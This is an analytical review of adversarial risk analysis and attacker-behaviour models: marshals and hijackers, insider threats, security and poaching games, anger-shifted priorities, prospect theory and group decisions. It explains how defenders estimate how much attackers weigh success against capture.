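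Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, contrast adversarial risk analysis with standard game theory, which usually assumes that each side knows the other's utilities and beliefs. Versions with private information still assume that both sides start from the same probabilities for what the other might be like. They consider this unrealistic in counterterrorism, where each side tries to conceal what it knows. Adversarial risk analysis advises only one side, so it needs only that side's opinions.

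The method is harder to apply when the attacker can't see the defence. In one example, the US government decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights while terrorists decide whether to hijack one. The government scores a successful hijacking at 0 if it used marshals and 10 if it didn't. Any other outcome scores 80 with marshals and 100 without. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 if there are marshals and 0.8 if there aren't. With these figures, marshals are the better choice if the probability of an attempt is above about 31%.

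To estimate that probability, the government must consider what the terrorists believe about marshals. Suppose they score success at 80, failure at 0 and not trying at 20, and agree with the government on the chances of success. They will try unless they think it more than 79% likely that marshals are on board. That belief may depend on what they think the government expects them to do, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua continue this reasoning only while the defender has information to add. At the next level, the defender uses a distribution that expresses ignorance, then tests whether the answer is sensitive to it.

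As in the earlier security games, capture is not a separate attribute. The 20-point gap between not trying and failing includes whatever the hijackers lose by getting caught.

The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of targets. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, considers a defender and an attacker who each divide their resources among targets in steps of a tenth. An exact solution takes about a million computations with two targets, 4 billion with three and 10 quadrillion with five. El-Amine instead simulates every option briefly, then spends most of the computing time on the promising ones. This method quickly found the best defence on a test problem with a known answer.

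*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) extends the method to attackers of unknown type who interfere repeatedly. It studies a convoy crossing a city during an insurgency, where an opponent can make routes worse. The traveller starts with probabilities for what type of opponent she faces and revises her beliefs about the routes as she goes. Adversarial risk analysis gave her an advantage in a designed experiment that varied four factors. The opponent in this version knows all the payoffs and costs, so he is better informed than most real attackers.

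### An oil rig and its forensic system

*A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity* includes an attacker who weighs damage against being identified. In its numerical example, the attacker places fixed weights of 97% on the rig owner's monetary loss and 3% on his own costs. His score for costs is 1 if he does nothing, 0.75 if he attacks and stays anonymous, and 0 if the owner identifies him.

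Without extra protection, an attack gets through 40% of the time. The owner then identifies the attacker 10% of the time, or 70% if she has bought a forensic system. The system therefore raises his overall risk of being identified from 4% to 28%, but because he gives costs a weight of only 3%, this lowers his expected utility by 0.005. In normal drilling conditions, if he expects the owner to bear any loss herself and keep drilling, attacking raises his expected utility by 0.23 without a forensic system and by 0.14 with one. Most of that difference comes from an oddity in the model: the attacker counts the price of the forensic system as damage to the owner, so he gains some utility from her spending even if he doesn't attack.

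The adversary attacks with or without the forensic system, so it doesn't deter him. The paper describes uncertainty about his preferences as central to the method, but its example doesn't include that uncertainty. If his weight on damage were unknown, the forensic system would look more useful. On the published figures, he does better by attacking when that weight is above 0.53 without the system and above 0.74 with it. If every weight from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the system would reduce the chance of an attack from 47% to 26%. Without the oddity, the chance would fall only to 35%.

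Insurance deters the attacker in the original example. If the owner insures the rig, she pays $500,000 whether or not he attacks, so he can't increase her loss. But if she expects no attack, her best choice is to go without insurance and keep drilling, which is the one combination that makes an attack worthwhile. The paper advises her to give the impression that she is insured.

### An employee who wants to remain unidentified

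*Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) applies the method to an organisation that fears an attack by one of its own staff. The organisation first chooses among security training, random audits and software that detects unusual activity. The insider then makes a small, medium or large attack, which succeeds or fails, and the organisation may or may not identify him. Finally, the organisation decides whether to upgrade its defences.

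The table shows the organisation's expected utility from each defence, first using attack probabilities that the organisation guesses directly and then using probabilities from 1,000 simulations of the insider's decision.

| Defence | Guessed probabilities | Simulated insider |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software | −9.9 | 8.8 |
| Security measures and training | −7.6 | −10.65 |
| Random audits | −56.8 | −48.22 |

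The simulation changes the best choice from training to detection software. The organisation had guessed that an insider facing the software would make a large attack 5% of the time, but the simulated insider does so 84% of the time. That favours the software, because large attacks are the least likely to succeed and, in this example, a successful large attack does no more harm than a small one.

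Strangely, though, the insider chooses a large attack because it will probably fail. He cares mostly about how the organisation responds. On a scale from −100 to 100, an outcome is worth close to 100 to him if the organisation leaves its defences alone and about −85 if it makes a major upgrade, whereas being identified rarely changes the value by more than 10 points. He expects an upgrade after a successful attack but probably none after a failed one. With the detection software in place, a failed large attack is therefore worth about 81 to him on average and a successful one about −52.

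Joshi and colleagues intended to model an insider who wants to succeed and remain unidentified. Each of their estimates looks reasonable on its own, so an analyst could easily miss the problem. A simple check is to compute the attacker's average utility for success and for failure before running the simulation. The insider also cannot choose to do nothing. If he could, and the organisation then left its defences unchanged, he would presumably prefer doing nothing to any attack.

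They also describe a version that includes workplace culture. Staff who feel watched may stop reporting suspicious behaviour, and one of them may even decide to attack. More defence can then make an attack more likely, which can't happen in the budget game.

Capture could have a larger effect in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019), where a firm fears that its competitor will flood its servers with traffic. The competitor can make from 0 to 30 attempts. The risk and cost of detection are the same as in the similar example earlier, so each attempt carries an expected penalty of about €4,900, plus €792 to launch. An attempt against an unprotected firm takes about €40,000 of business on average, so the risk of detection would have to be roughly eight times as high to cancel the gain.

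In the simulation, the competitor never attacks if the firm buys the largest protection service, which can absorb a terabit of traffic per second. Otherwise he always attacks. The best combination of defences includes this service, which costs €12,000 a year. The service deters him by removing his chance of success and doesn't change his risk of detection.

### What deterrence is worth

To justify buying a defence, an agency may have to say how much of the defence's benefit comes from deterrence. John and colleagues divide the benefit into a change in the attacker's choices, a better chance of stopping attacks, and less damage from those that succeed. In their earlier example of sniffer dogs at an airport, the values of the first two parts added up to more than the total saving.

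The overlap is $18 million, so the value of deterrence depends on the order of the calculation. If the analyst starts with no dogs and changes only the attack probabilities, deterrence is worth $28.2 million. If the analyst first counts the extra attacks that dogs stop and then changes the attack probabilities, deterrence is worth only $10.2 million. John and colleagues' general definition uses the second order, but their worked example uses the first. An agency comparing two defences needs to use the same order for both.

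The part called deterrence also includes displacement. When the company with the shop and the warehouse posts its guard at the shop on 75% of nights, its expected loss falls from 4.1 to 1.6. The change in the thief's choices alone would save 2.2, but his probability of staying at home rises only from 4% to 11%. Most of the saving comes from his raids moving to the warehouse, where the company has less to lose. If someone else owned the warehouse, the same calculation would count that owner's new losses as a benefit of the guard.

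*Partitioning the expected value of countermeasures with an application to terrorism* (John, Dillon and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to published studies of defending airliners against shoulder-fired missiles.

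## What people's choices as attackers show about the weight on capture

An analyst can estimate an attacker's criterion weights from the choices the attacker makes. This is useful because experts can misjudge what an attacker wants, and attackers seldom agree to answer questions. Most of the evidence comes from online games in which volunteers play the attacker. In these games, researchers know the exact odds and payoffs behind every choice. They almost never know these for a real attack.

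### From choices to weights

If an attacker always took the option with the highest utility, a single odd choice would rule out a whole set of weights. Real people are less consistent than that, so analysts usually turn utilities into probabilities with a softmax rule. The probability of option *t* is

e^(λUₜ) / (the sum of e^(λU) over all the options),

where λ measures how consistently the attacker picks the better option. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best. If two attacks have utilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and λ is 5, the first has a probability of 88%. Adding 1 to both utilities leaves it at 88%, because only the difference between them counts, so the rule avoids the fault in Paté-Cornell and Guikema's method.

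The analyst then looks for the weights that would have made the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose 100 robbers choose between the earlier plan A (0.8 chance of success, 0.6 risk of capture) and plan B (0.5 and 0.2), and sixty take plan A. If *w* is the weight on success and utility is additive, plan A is worth 0.7*w* − 0.4 more than plan B. With λ = 10, the best estimate of *w* is 0.63, which gives plan A a probability of about 60%. With λ = 2, the best estimate is 0.86. From one pair of plans, the analyst can't tell robbers who care a little more about success from robbers who care a lot more but choose carelessly. To distinguish them, she needs their choices from several different sets of options.

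### The guards and the treasures

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) used a game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport, in which three guards protected eight gates. For each gate, players saw the probability that it was guarded, the reward for attacking it if it was unguarded, the penalty if it was guarded, and what the defender would gain or lose. Each player then chose one gate to attack. Players earned a dollar plus a bonus that depended on their results.

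The expected value of a gate is *x* × penalty + (1 − *x*) × reward, where *x* is the probability of a guard. Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum,

w₁ × *x* + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty,

and put that into the softmax rule. They called the result the subjective utility quantal response model, or SUQR. It looks wrong at first, because it adds a probability to the payoffs instead of multiplying them by it. They suggest that people may follow simple rules of thumb that a sum captures better.

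They estimated the weights from 33 players and tested the model on 100 other sets of payoffs. The model's predicted spread of choices was statistically compatible with the actual spread in 51% of the sets, compared with 8% for a softmax rule based on expected value.

The weight on *x* was −9.85, but this does not by itself show that the players feared getting caught. A player who cared only about expected value would also have a large negative weight, because a guard turns his reward into a penalty. Near the values for a middling gate, with a reward of 5.5, a penalty of −5.5 and a guard three-eighths of the time, expected value behaves like a weighted sum with the weights in the first row of the table. The last column gives the extra reward that makes up for ten more percentage points of guard probability.

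| Attacker | Guard probability | Reward | Penalty | Extra reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −11 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 27 intelligence experts, 8 gates | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Online players, 8 gates | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Online players, 24 gates | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.9 |

The experts, who had all served in an Israeli intelligence unit, traded reward against risk much as expected value implies. The online players wanted about 50% more reward than expected value implies. This comparison is rough because the expected-value trade-off differs from gate to gate. Only the excess over the first row could reflect a separate dislike of capture.

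### Nine models and a thousand players

Cui and John (2014), in *Empirical Comparisons of Descriptive Multi-objective Adversary Models in Stackelberg Security Games*, fitted nine models to data from three online experiments with eight guarded gates. In the first, 102 people played 40 rounds each; in the second, 653 played 25 rounds each; and in the third, 294 played 25 to 33 rounds each. The payoffs, the guards' strategies and the procedure differed between experiments.

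One multi-attribute model is a weighted sum of the probability of a guard, the player's expected value and the defender's expected value, which the player may want to reduce. Another model uses expected value plus a bonus for the least protected gate.

Cui and John compared the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which equals 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to all the observed choices. A lower AIC is better, and an extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1. An AIC means little by itself, so the table also gives, in brackets, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the gate a player chose.

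| Model | 102 players | 653 players | 294 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16968 (12.5%) | 67894 (12.5%) | 35508 (12.5%) |
| Expected value | 15036 (16%) | 60674 (16%) | 33334 (14%) |
| Expected value plus bonus | 14820 (16%) | 50548 (21%) | 27802 (20%) |
| SUQR | 14670 (17%) | 52014 (20%) | 25445 (23%) |
| Multi-attribute | 14973 (16%) | 45335 (25%) | 26540 (21%) |
| Best of the nine | 14624 (17%) | 43265 (27%) | 22592 (27%) |

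The best model in each experiment was an extension of SUQR that also gives weight to the defender's payoffs. In the first experiment, it also included an exponent for risk attitude.

Expected value came last of the nine models in all three experiments. The bonus model gives the clearest evidence that players avoided guards more than expected value implies, because it changes only the appeal of the least guarded gate. In each experiment, that change accounts for more than half of the improvement from expected value to the best model. Even the best models typically gave only about a one-in-four chance, or less, to the gate a player chose. They are therefore more useful to a defender who faces many attackers than to one trying to predict a single attack.

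The multi-attribute model's weight on getting caught was −0.06 in the first experiment, −0.32 in the second and −0.66 in the third. These weights are not a reliable measure of how much more one group feared capture than another, because the model's terms overlap. Cui and John point out that the model counts the probability of a guard twice, once directly and once within the player's expected value. The probability also enters through the defender's expected value. These three terms tend to rise and fall together, so the fitting procedure can move weight from one to another without changing the predictions much. In the third experiment, the player's own expected value had a weight of −0.01, although players presumably cared about their scores.

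Estimates of the players' attitude to risk also depend on the model. Cui and John added an exponent for risk attitude to both expected value and SUQR. The players looked risk-averse in all three experiments under the first model, but risk-seeking under the second. A likely reason is that only the exponent can account for avoidance of guards in the expected-value model, whereas SUQR already has a weight for it.

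In the second and third experiments, players gave the defender's payoffs about as much weight as their own. Cui and John had expected real attackers to give up some of their own reward to hurt an enemy, and these players seem to have done so even though the defender was not a real enemy.

Cui and John also fitted each player separately and found that no model suited everyone. Expected value was the best model for only 14 of the 1,049 players. The multi-attribute model was best for 224, and a version of SUQR with five separate weights was best for 381. The model that did best overall in the first experiment was best for only 8 of its 102 players. Cui and John conclude that a defender should allow for different types of attacker. Some of the variety is probably luck, because 25 choices among eight gates are not many for picking one model out of nine.

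### What a guard stands for in these games

As in the earlier security games, a player who met a guard failed and was caught in a single event, so his choices can't reveal separate weights on success and staying free. Players also had to attack something, so the experiments can show how guards displace attacks but not how much risk of capture would deter someone altogether. The most a player could lose was part of a small bonus. Someone who risks ten years in prison might avoid guards much more, or might be one of the few people whom prison doesn't frighten.

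Dehghani Abbasi, Short and colleagues, in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, had 167 people play another game, collecting stars from six metro stations patrolled by two officers. A player who met an officer got no stars at that station but kept those he already had. The fitted weights were −4.60 on the probability of an officer and 0.385 on each star, so players needed about 1.2 extra stars to accept ten more percentage points of risk. A player maximizing expected stars would need about one extra at an average station. The players were thus a little more averse to officers than the lost stars could justify, and fear of punishment can't be the reason because the game had no further penalty for getting caught.

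### A preference or a misread probability

The players might have avoided guards too much because they disliked meeting them, or because they took the stated probabilities to be higher than they were. Dehghani Abbasi and colleagues allowed for the second explanation by passing each probability *p* through a curve,

f(*p*) = δ*p*^γ / (δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ),

where δ sets the curve's height and γ its shape. The best fit had δ = 3.4 and γ = 1.6, which turns a 5% chance of an officer into 3% and a 30% chance into 47%. This S-shape is the reverse of the one in prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of decisions under risk, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

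Adding the curve also improved the model's predictions on the 30% of the data that the researchers had set aside for testing. They note that Cui and John did not make this check. The curve also reduced the weights on the probability of an officer by about a third. The players' choices had not changed, so part of what had counted as dislike of officers now counted as a distorted view of the odds.

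That doesn't prove the players misread anything. The model uses only the weight multiplied by f(*p*), so a player who reads 30% correctly but finds it nearly half as bad as certainty would make the same choices as one who misreads it as nearly 50%. This is a form of the earlier difficulty in separating an attacker's weights from his beliefs.

Varying the penalty could help an experimenter tell whether players overweight the risk of capture or simply dislike guards. If a player treats a 30% risk as 47%, the extra 17 percentage points deter the player more as the penalty grows, whereas a simple dislike of guards deters the player by the same amount at any penalty. SUQR can't represent this difference because it adds the guard probability and the penalty as separate terms instead of multiplying them.

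The shape of the curve can reverse the sign of the weight. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues had players act as poachers, who set a snare in one of 25 cells of a park while nine rangers protected nine of the cells. On the first map, players avoided the most heavily guarded cells and chose ones with low to moderate protection. But SUQR gave a weight of +2.88 on the probability of a ranger and −0.19 on the reward, which would mean that players preferred cells with more protection and fewer animals. The weight on rangers became negative once Kar and colleagues added an S-shaped curve.

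They blame the linear treatment of probability. The correlation between the two attributes probably contributed too. Rangers usually protect the cells with the most animals, so a player who chooses those cells also goes where the rangers are, which makes it easy to mistake the effect of one attribute for the effect of the other when fitting the model.

Kar and colleagues prove that if attackers were drawn to rangers, the defender's best plan would be to guard the same cells every time. A defender who made this error would therefore leave the other cells unguarded, and attacks there would always succeed.

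The same experiment provides some evidence that perception plays a part. The players returned for five rounds, and each time the screen showed the current probability of a ranger in every cell. About 75% of those who had just succeeded next attacked a similar cell, compared with 52% of those who had just failed. One round's result was no guide to the odds in the next, but the players seem to have treated it as one, although some may have been repeating a habit.

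### How terrorists describe the risk

In *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk, Attack Planning, and Attack Commission*, Gill, Marchment and colleagues looked for cost-benefit reasoning of this kind in terrorists' autobiographies. CREST says they studied over 80 books, and it quotes several. Michael Stone, a loyalist who attacked a republican funeral in Belfast in 1988, wrote that he judged the odds to be "at least 60:40 against me" and thought the chance of killing the republican leadership was worth it.

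If Stone's odds covered success and escape together, the attack was worth at most 0.4 to him on the earlier scale from 0 to 1, so staying at home must have been worth less than that. He was not reckless about every target. When he earlier planned to kill the politician Owen Carron, he ruled out Carron's home because of its cameras and sensors and chose his constituency clinic as the weakest point in his routine, a shift that counts as displacement in the weighted model.

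Gerry Bradley of the IRA recalled that his unit regularly cancelled operations when a surveillance helicopter was up. The unit may have feared capture or only failure, and the same is true of a player who avoids a guarded gate. The Canadian group Direct Action is a clearer case. According to its former member Ann Hansen, the group kept some actions small so that people could take part without fearing serious prison time. Here the length of the prison sentence affected the plan separately from the chance of success, and no version of the gate game allows for that.

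Hansen also wrote that a run of small crimes made her more confident of getting away with things, until she felt quite relaxed on a mission. CREST reports that past success has the same effect on other criminals, and the effect resembles the one in the poaching game. Hansen describes a change in what she believed about the risk and does not suggest that she minded prison any less.

Autobiographies are limited evidence because their writers survived, often wrote long afterwards, and may have wanted to look more calculating than they were. The books show that many attackers think about security and sometimes about prison, but not how much chance of success they would give up to lower their risk of capture.

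### Predictions put to use

A defender can also test estimated weights by building a defence on them. Nguyen and colleagues compared guard schedules based on SUQR with those from MATCH, a method that limits the defender's losses if the attacker departs from his best choice. Over 22 sets of payoffs, SUQR did significantly better against online players in 13 and significantly worse in one. Against the intelligence experts, it did better in six and worse in three, using weights still taken from the online players.

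The poaching game gave a less encouraging result. After one round, Kar and colleagues computed new patrols from SUQR weights that already included the probability curve. On one map, these patrols gave the rangers an average score of −5.26 in the second round, compared with −0.18 for patrols that ignored the players' preferences and only guarded against the worst case. The first round had shown the players only a narrow range of patrol levels, so the weights predicted their reactions to other levels poorly. The SUQR patrols first outscored the cautious ones there in the fourth round.

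*Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) explains why accurate prediction does not always lead to the best defence, and works out when it does. As a remedy, *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) fitted the model directly to the defender's results, using data from Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, and improved the defender's expected utility by up to 33% in games with eight targets. This procedure chooses weights because they lead to good defences, so they are even harder to interpret as the attacker's preferences. The paper also notes that the models leave out influences such as a target's position on the screen.

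Field data come mainly from poaching. In *CAPTURE*, Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016) analysed 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Their model accounts for the many signs of poaching that rangers miss, which matters a great deal for estimating the weight on capture. Suppose poachers set ten snares in a quiet area, where rangers find 20% of them, and six in a well-patrolled area, where rangers find half. The records would show two snares in the quiet area and three in the other, so a model that treated these counts as complete would imply that patrols attract poachers.

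A later model had a month's trial in the same park. Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017) report in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* that rangers who followed its predictions found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares that poachers had not yet set. In *Real-World Evaluation and Deployment of Adversary Attack Prediction Models*, Ford reports that a model built on real poaching data outperformed earlier ones developed in the laboratory. These results show that poachers' choices of location are partly predictable, but they are weak evidence of how much poachers fear rangers, because a model can predict where snares are by learning where the animals and paths are.

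In *Modelling the spatial decision making of terrorists*, Marchment and Gill propose a discrete choice approach, from the family of methods that includes SUQR. It assumes that an attacker picks the place with the best perceived combination of reward, risk and effort, and it estimates the influence of several factors at once. When applied to real attacks, it has the same gap as the gate game, because the records include only people who went ahead and omit anyone deterred by the risk of capture.

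## Whether an adversary has one stable set of weights

A detective's answers, a ranking of targets or a record of past choices gives the defender an attacker's weights at one time, and she uses them to predict an attack at another. In doing so she relies on three premises:

1. The attacker's weights don't change between the estimate and the attack.
2. He treats probabilities consistently, so ten extra points of capture risk cost him the same wherever on the scale they fall.
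3. He is a single agent, or a group that chooses as if it were one.

Probably nobody satisfies all three exactly. The defender needs to know whether they fail badly enough to change the attack she should expect.

### Weights that shift with events

Suppose a gang leader weights success and staying free equally, so the model predicts he will choose plan B (a 0.5 chance of success and a 0.2 risk of capture) over plan A (0.8 and 0.6). Then the police kill his brother. If success now matters twice as much to him as staying free, his weight on success rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Plan A scores higher than plan B when that weight is above 4/7, so he switches to plan A, although neither plan has changed.

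Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller (2012), in *Modeling State-Dependent Priorities of Malicious Agents*, built a model of such shifts. It keeps the weighted sum but makes each weight depend on *s*, the strength of feelings such as anger at time *t*:

U(*t*) = w₁(*s*)u₁ + w₂(*s*)u₂ + … + wₘ(*s*)uₘ.

The single-attribute utilities stay fixed. Anger raises the weight on whatever would relieve it, which leaves less for everything else.

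Their example is a terrorist group with four objectives: revenge, renown, a political reaction and low operating cost. A simulation tracks how outside events feed the desire for each of the first three. For revenge, the desire *R* changes each month by

*R* × (ln(*c* × deaths) − 1) / *T*,

where *c* measures the group's sensitivity to deaths on its own side and *T* is the time it takes to react. With *c* = 0.1 and *T* = 10 months, a month with 100 deaths raises the desire by 13%, and a month with 20 deaths lets it fall by 3%. The analyst then gives the strongest desire 100 points, scales the others against it and converts the points to weights.

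The table uses three of the options that Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller scored from 0 to 100. The weights are invented. Before an enemy air raid, low cost has half the weight and the other objectives share the rest equally. After the raid, revenge counts three times as much relative to the others as it did before.

| Option | Revenge | Renown | Reaction | Low cost | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
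| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 37.5 |
| Bomb in a public place | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 56.7 | 47.5 |
| Bombs on public transport | 60 | 75 | 60 | 30 | 47.5 | 50.6 |

The group switches to the deadlier attack once revenge counts about 2.4 times as much as before.

In this model, capture is only a trigger, not an attribute. When members are captured or killed, the group's desire for renown increases. Doing nothing scores 0 on renown, so arrests in the model can only make it less attractive. A defender who wanted to study deterrence would have to add staying free as a fifth objective, then decide whether an arrest does more to deter the group or to increase its desire for renown.

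Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller illustrate the model with Libya's priorities between the American air strikes of April 1986 and the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988. They choose hypothetical values for Libya's sensitivities and suggest counting the reported death of Gaddafi's adopted daughter as many deaths. The example shows how the model would work, but anyone who knows about the bombing can find sensitivities that make the model predict it.

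### An experiment on anger

In the doctoral thesis that includes this model, Sri Bhashyam tested whether anger shifts weights. The participants were students on a summer course in judgement and decision making at the London School of Economics. Of the 76 recruited, 59 appear in the three groups compared.

Each student imagined running a family firm that was bidding for a lucrative partnership. In the neutral story, nothing went wrong. In the anger story, the student's business partner, a lifelong family friend, had sold trade secrets to a competitor. In the fear story, the partner had been arrested on unrelated charges. The students then ranked revenge, reputation and success, and gave each a swing weight.

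The fear story didn't work, since its readers reported no more fear than the neutral group. The differences in weights across all three groups were not statistically significant. Sri Bhashyam then left out the fear group and compared the other two.

| Objective | Neutral (23 students) | Anger (18 students) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | 15% | 21% | 0.04 |
| Reputation | 39% | 40% | 0.79 |
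| Success | 45% | 40% | 0.04 |

The evidence is suggestive at best. The two significant results are hardly independent, because the weights sum to 100% and one can't rise unless another falls. A standard correction for testing three objectives would also require a p-value below 0.017.

Revenge was worth a third as much as success to the neutral group and about half as much to the angry one, so a neutral student would give up all of the revenge for a gain of more than 33% of the range on success, and an angry one for a gain of more than about 53%. If the shift is real, it changes their choices only when the gain lies between those figures. The angry students were keener on shouting at the partner in private (66 against 43 on a scale of 100), but they were no less committed to winning the bid.

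The anger story changed the students' mood, but it also gave them a reason for revenge that the neutral story did not. Even a calm reader might want revenge after a betrayal. Sri Bhashyam cites the view of the economists Stigler and Becker that people's underlying tastes stay the same and only their choices change. On that view, the students always cared about repaying an injury, and the betrayal made that concern relevant.

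Both explanations predict more revenge the next day, but their predictions for the next year differ because anger fades while a grievance may last. The distinction matters for planning next year's patrols, though a defender who has to act soon after a provocation can ignore it.

A provocation may also change what the attacker believes. In their later review, Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller cite evidence that anger makes people more optimistic and more willing to take risks, while fear has the opposite effect. A leader who switches to plan A after his brother's death may therefore value his freedom as much as before but think the police are less likely to catch him.

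The defender can allow for moderate drift by using random weights with a wider spread. That makes her less confident, but she still won't know when the weights have moved or in which direction. After a major event she would do better to ask her experts again.

### Probabilities that don't count equally

Prospect theory treats each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. It also replaces the probabilities in an expected-utility calculation with decision weights, which overstate small probabilities and understate large ones. People whose choices fit the theory tend to be cautious about gains and to gamble to avoid losses.

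Suppose a thief can choose between a certain haul of 40 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. If he measures outcomes from zero, the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 give the certain haul a value of 25.7 and the gamble 24.2, so he takes the certain haul. If a rival has just stolen 60 and the thief measures from that instead, the certain haul becomes a loss of 20, worth −31.4, and the gamble is worth −26.7, so he gambles.

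Phillips and Pohl (2014), in *Prospect theory and terrorist choice*, applied this idea to lone attackers who want to match or exceed a predecessor's casualties. They used about four decades of international terrorism records to estimate how the casualties from eight methods of attack vary, then ranked the methods for reference points of one to five casualties. Each cell of the table gives the rank under a normal distribution of casualties, followed by the rank under a log-normal one, which rules out negative numbers.

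| Method | Reference point 1 | Reference point 3 | Reference point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassination | 1st, 1st | 2nd, 1st | 7th, 6th |
| Bombing | 2nd, 4th | 1st, 2nd | 1st, 1st |
| Armed attack | 6th, 6th | 4th, 4th | 2nd, 2nd |
| Kidnapping | 3rd, 2nd | 8th, 8th | 8th, 8th |

An attacker with a low reference point will probably reach it by any method, so he prefers a predictable one. If his reference point is high, most results would fall short of it, so he prefers methods whose results vary more.

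The ranking is fragile. In the log-normal version with a reference point of five, the values of the top five methods range only from 10.00 to 10.02. At much higher reference points, different methods rank first under the two distributions. The model's only attribute is casualties, so it would give the same ranking for an attacker who feared prison and one who didn't. Phillips and Pohl compare their results with what past attackers did, but they don't check whether those attackers were copying anyone.

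Phillips and Pohl offer some evidence that terrorists measure themselves against others. Stefan Wisniewski of the Red Army Faction, a West German group, said in a prison interview that his group could have learned from the "sense of proportion" another group had shown in a kidnapping. Phillips and Pohl think he was referring to the scale of the action, but he could equally have been expressing regret at having gone too far.

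The weighted model can accommodate a reference point if the analyst makes beating the rival a separate attribute. Suppose the thief's utility for loot is the square-root curve used earlier, so he normally takes the certain haul. If he puts a weight of more than about 0.21 on beating the rival's 60, he gambles, and ordinary expected utility explains both choices.

Decision weights are a bigger problem for the assumption that an adversary has one stable set of criterion weights. With Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, raising the risk of capture from 0 to 10% adds 0.17 to its decision weight, but raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.06. If a defender used this attacker's choices among low-risk targets to estimate how much weight he puts on staying free, the defender would overestimate how much extra cameras would deter him at a high-risk target.

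She can't simply correct for the standard curve either. In the metro-station game described earlier, players behaved as if the curve had the opposite shape, and Phillips and Pohl warn that parameters taken from one experiment may mean little elsewhere. It is safest for her to estimate the weight from risks close to the ones she wants to predict, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range.

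### Leaders and the people they send

In an earlier example, a leader with a weight of 0.8 on success preferred plan A, but the man he wanted to send, with a weight of 0.4, refused it and would accept plan B. A model using their average weight of 0.6 would predict plan A, which can't happen because the man won't carry it out.

An analyst who uses the average would also miss a way to stop them. If the defender raises plan B's risk of capture from 0.2 to 0.35, the man expects to gain 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 in success and lose 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 in freedom, so he refuses that plan too. The leader still wants an attack but needs a bolder recruit to carry it out. A single attacker with a weight of 0.6 would carry out plan A despite the change.

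Even a group of equals may not behave like its average member. Suppose three leaders put weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 on success and vote on each pair of options. An agent with their average weight, again 0.6, would choose plan A, but the first two leaders prefer plan B and outvote the third. With only two attributes and additive utilities, the group always votes like a single agent with the middle member's weight.

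With three attributes it may not. Suppose each of three leaders cares about only one thing:

| Plan | Success | Staying free | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

By two votes to one, the group prefers Y to X, X to Z and Z to Y. No set of weights can reproduce that cycle, and the plan the group adopts depends on the order of the votes.

Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller defend treating a terrorist organisation as a single decision maker, arguing that it has a military-style hierarchy. Yet they also advise analysts to treat the planners as angry and risk-seeking and the foot soldiers as possibly fearful and risk-averse. This advice rests largely on general research into emotion, but if it is right, the person who chooses the attack and the person who carries it out differ in their attitude to risk as well as in their weights.

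The political scientist Max Abrahms (2015) reports in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* that operatives gain autonomy and become more inclined to attack civilians as they move further from their leaders. To predict a distant cell's target, the defender may therefore need the operatives' weights, even if the leaders decided to attack.

Groups can use money to narrow this gap. Gwern, in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, quotes a RAND study which found that al-Qaeda in Iraq kept imprisoned members on the payroll as an obligation to their families. Suppose such a payment halved the harm that the reluctant man in the example expected from capture. His weight on capture would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, while his weight on success would stay at 0.4. He would now accept plan A, with an expected gain of 0.32 and an expected loss of 0.18. The group would then act as its leader wanted, but a defender who could cut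 off the payments would divide it again.

When the defender can't treat the group as one agent, she can model each decision separately. The leader proposes an attack, and it happens only if the operative accepts. She then needs separate weights for the leader and the operative.

### Abrahms's case against political motives

Analysts usually assume that terrorists want political change. Abrahms (2008), in *What Terrorists Really Want*, calls this the strategic model and breaks it into three assumptions: terrorists have fairly stable political goals, they compare the political payoffs of their main options, and they choose terrorism when it promises the best return. He then sets out seven habits of terrorist organisations that contradict it:

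- They don't achieve their stated goals by attacking civilians.
- They never use terrorism as a last resort and seldom become peaceful parties.
- They reject compromises that offer significant concessions.
- Their political demands keep changing.
- They generally leave attacks unclaimed, so governments can't respond with concessions.
- They often fight groups with the same platform more than the common enemy.
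- They carry on after repeated failure, or after their grievance has been settled.

Abrahms doesn't conclude that terrorists are irrational. He thinks they are rational people who use terrorism mainly to form close ties with one another.

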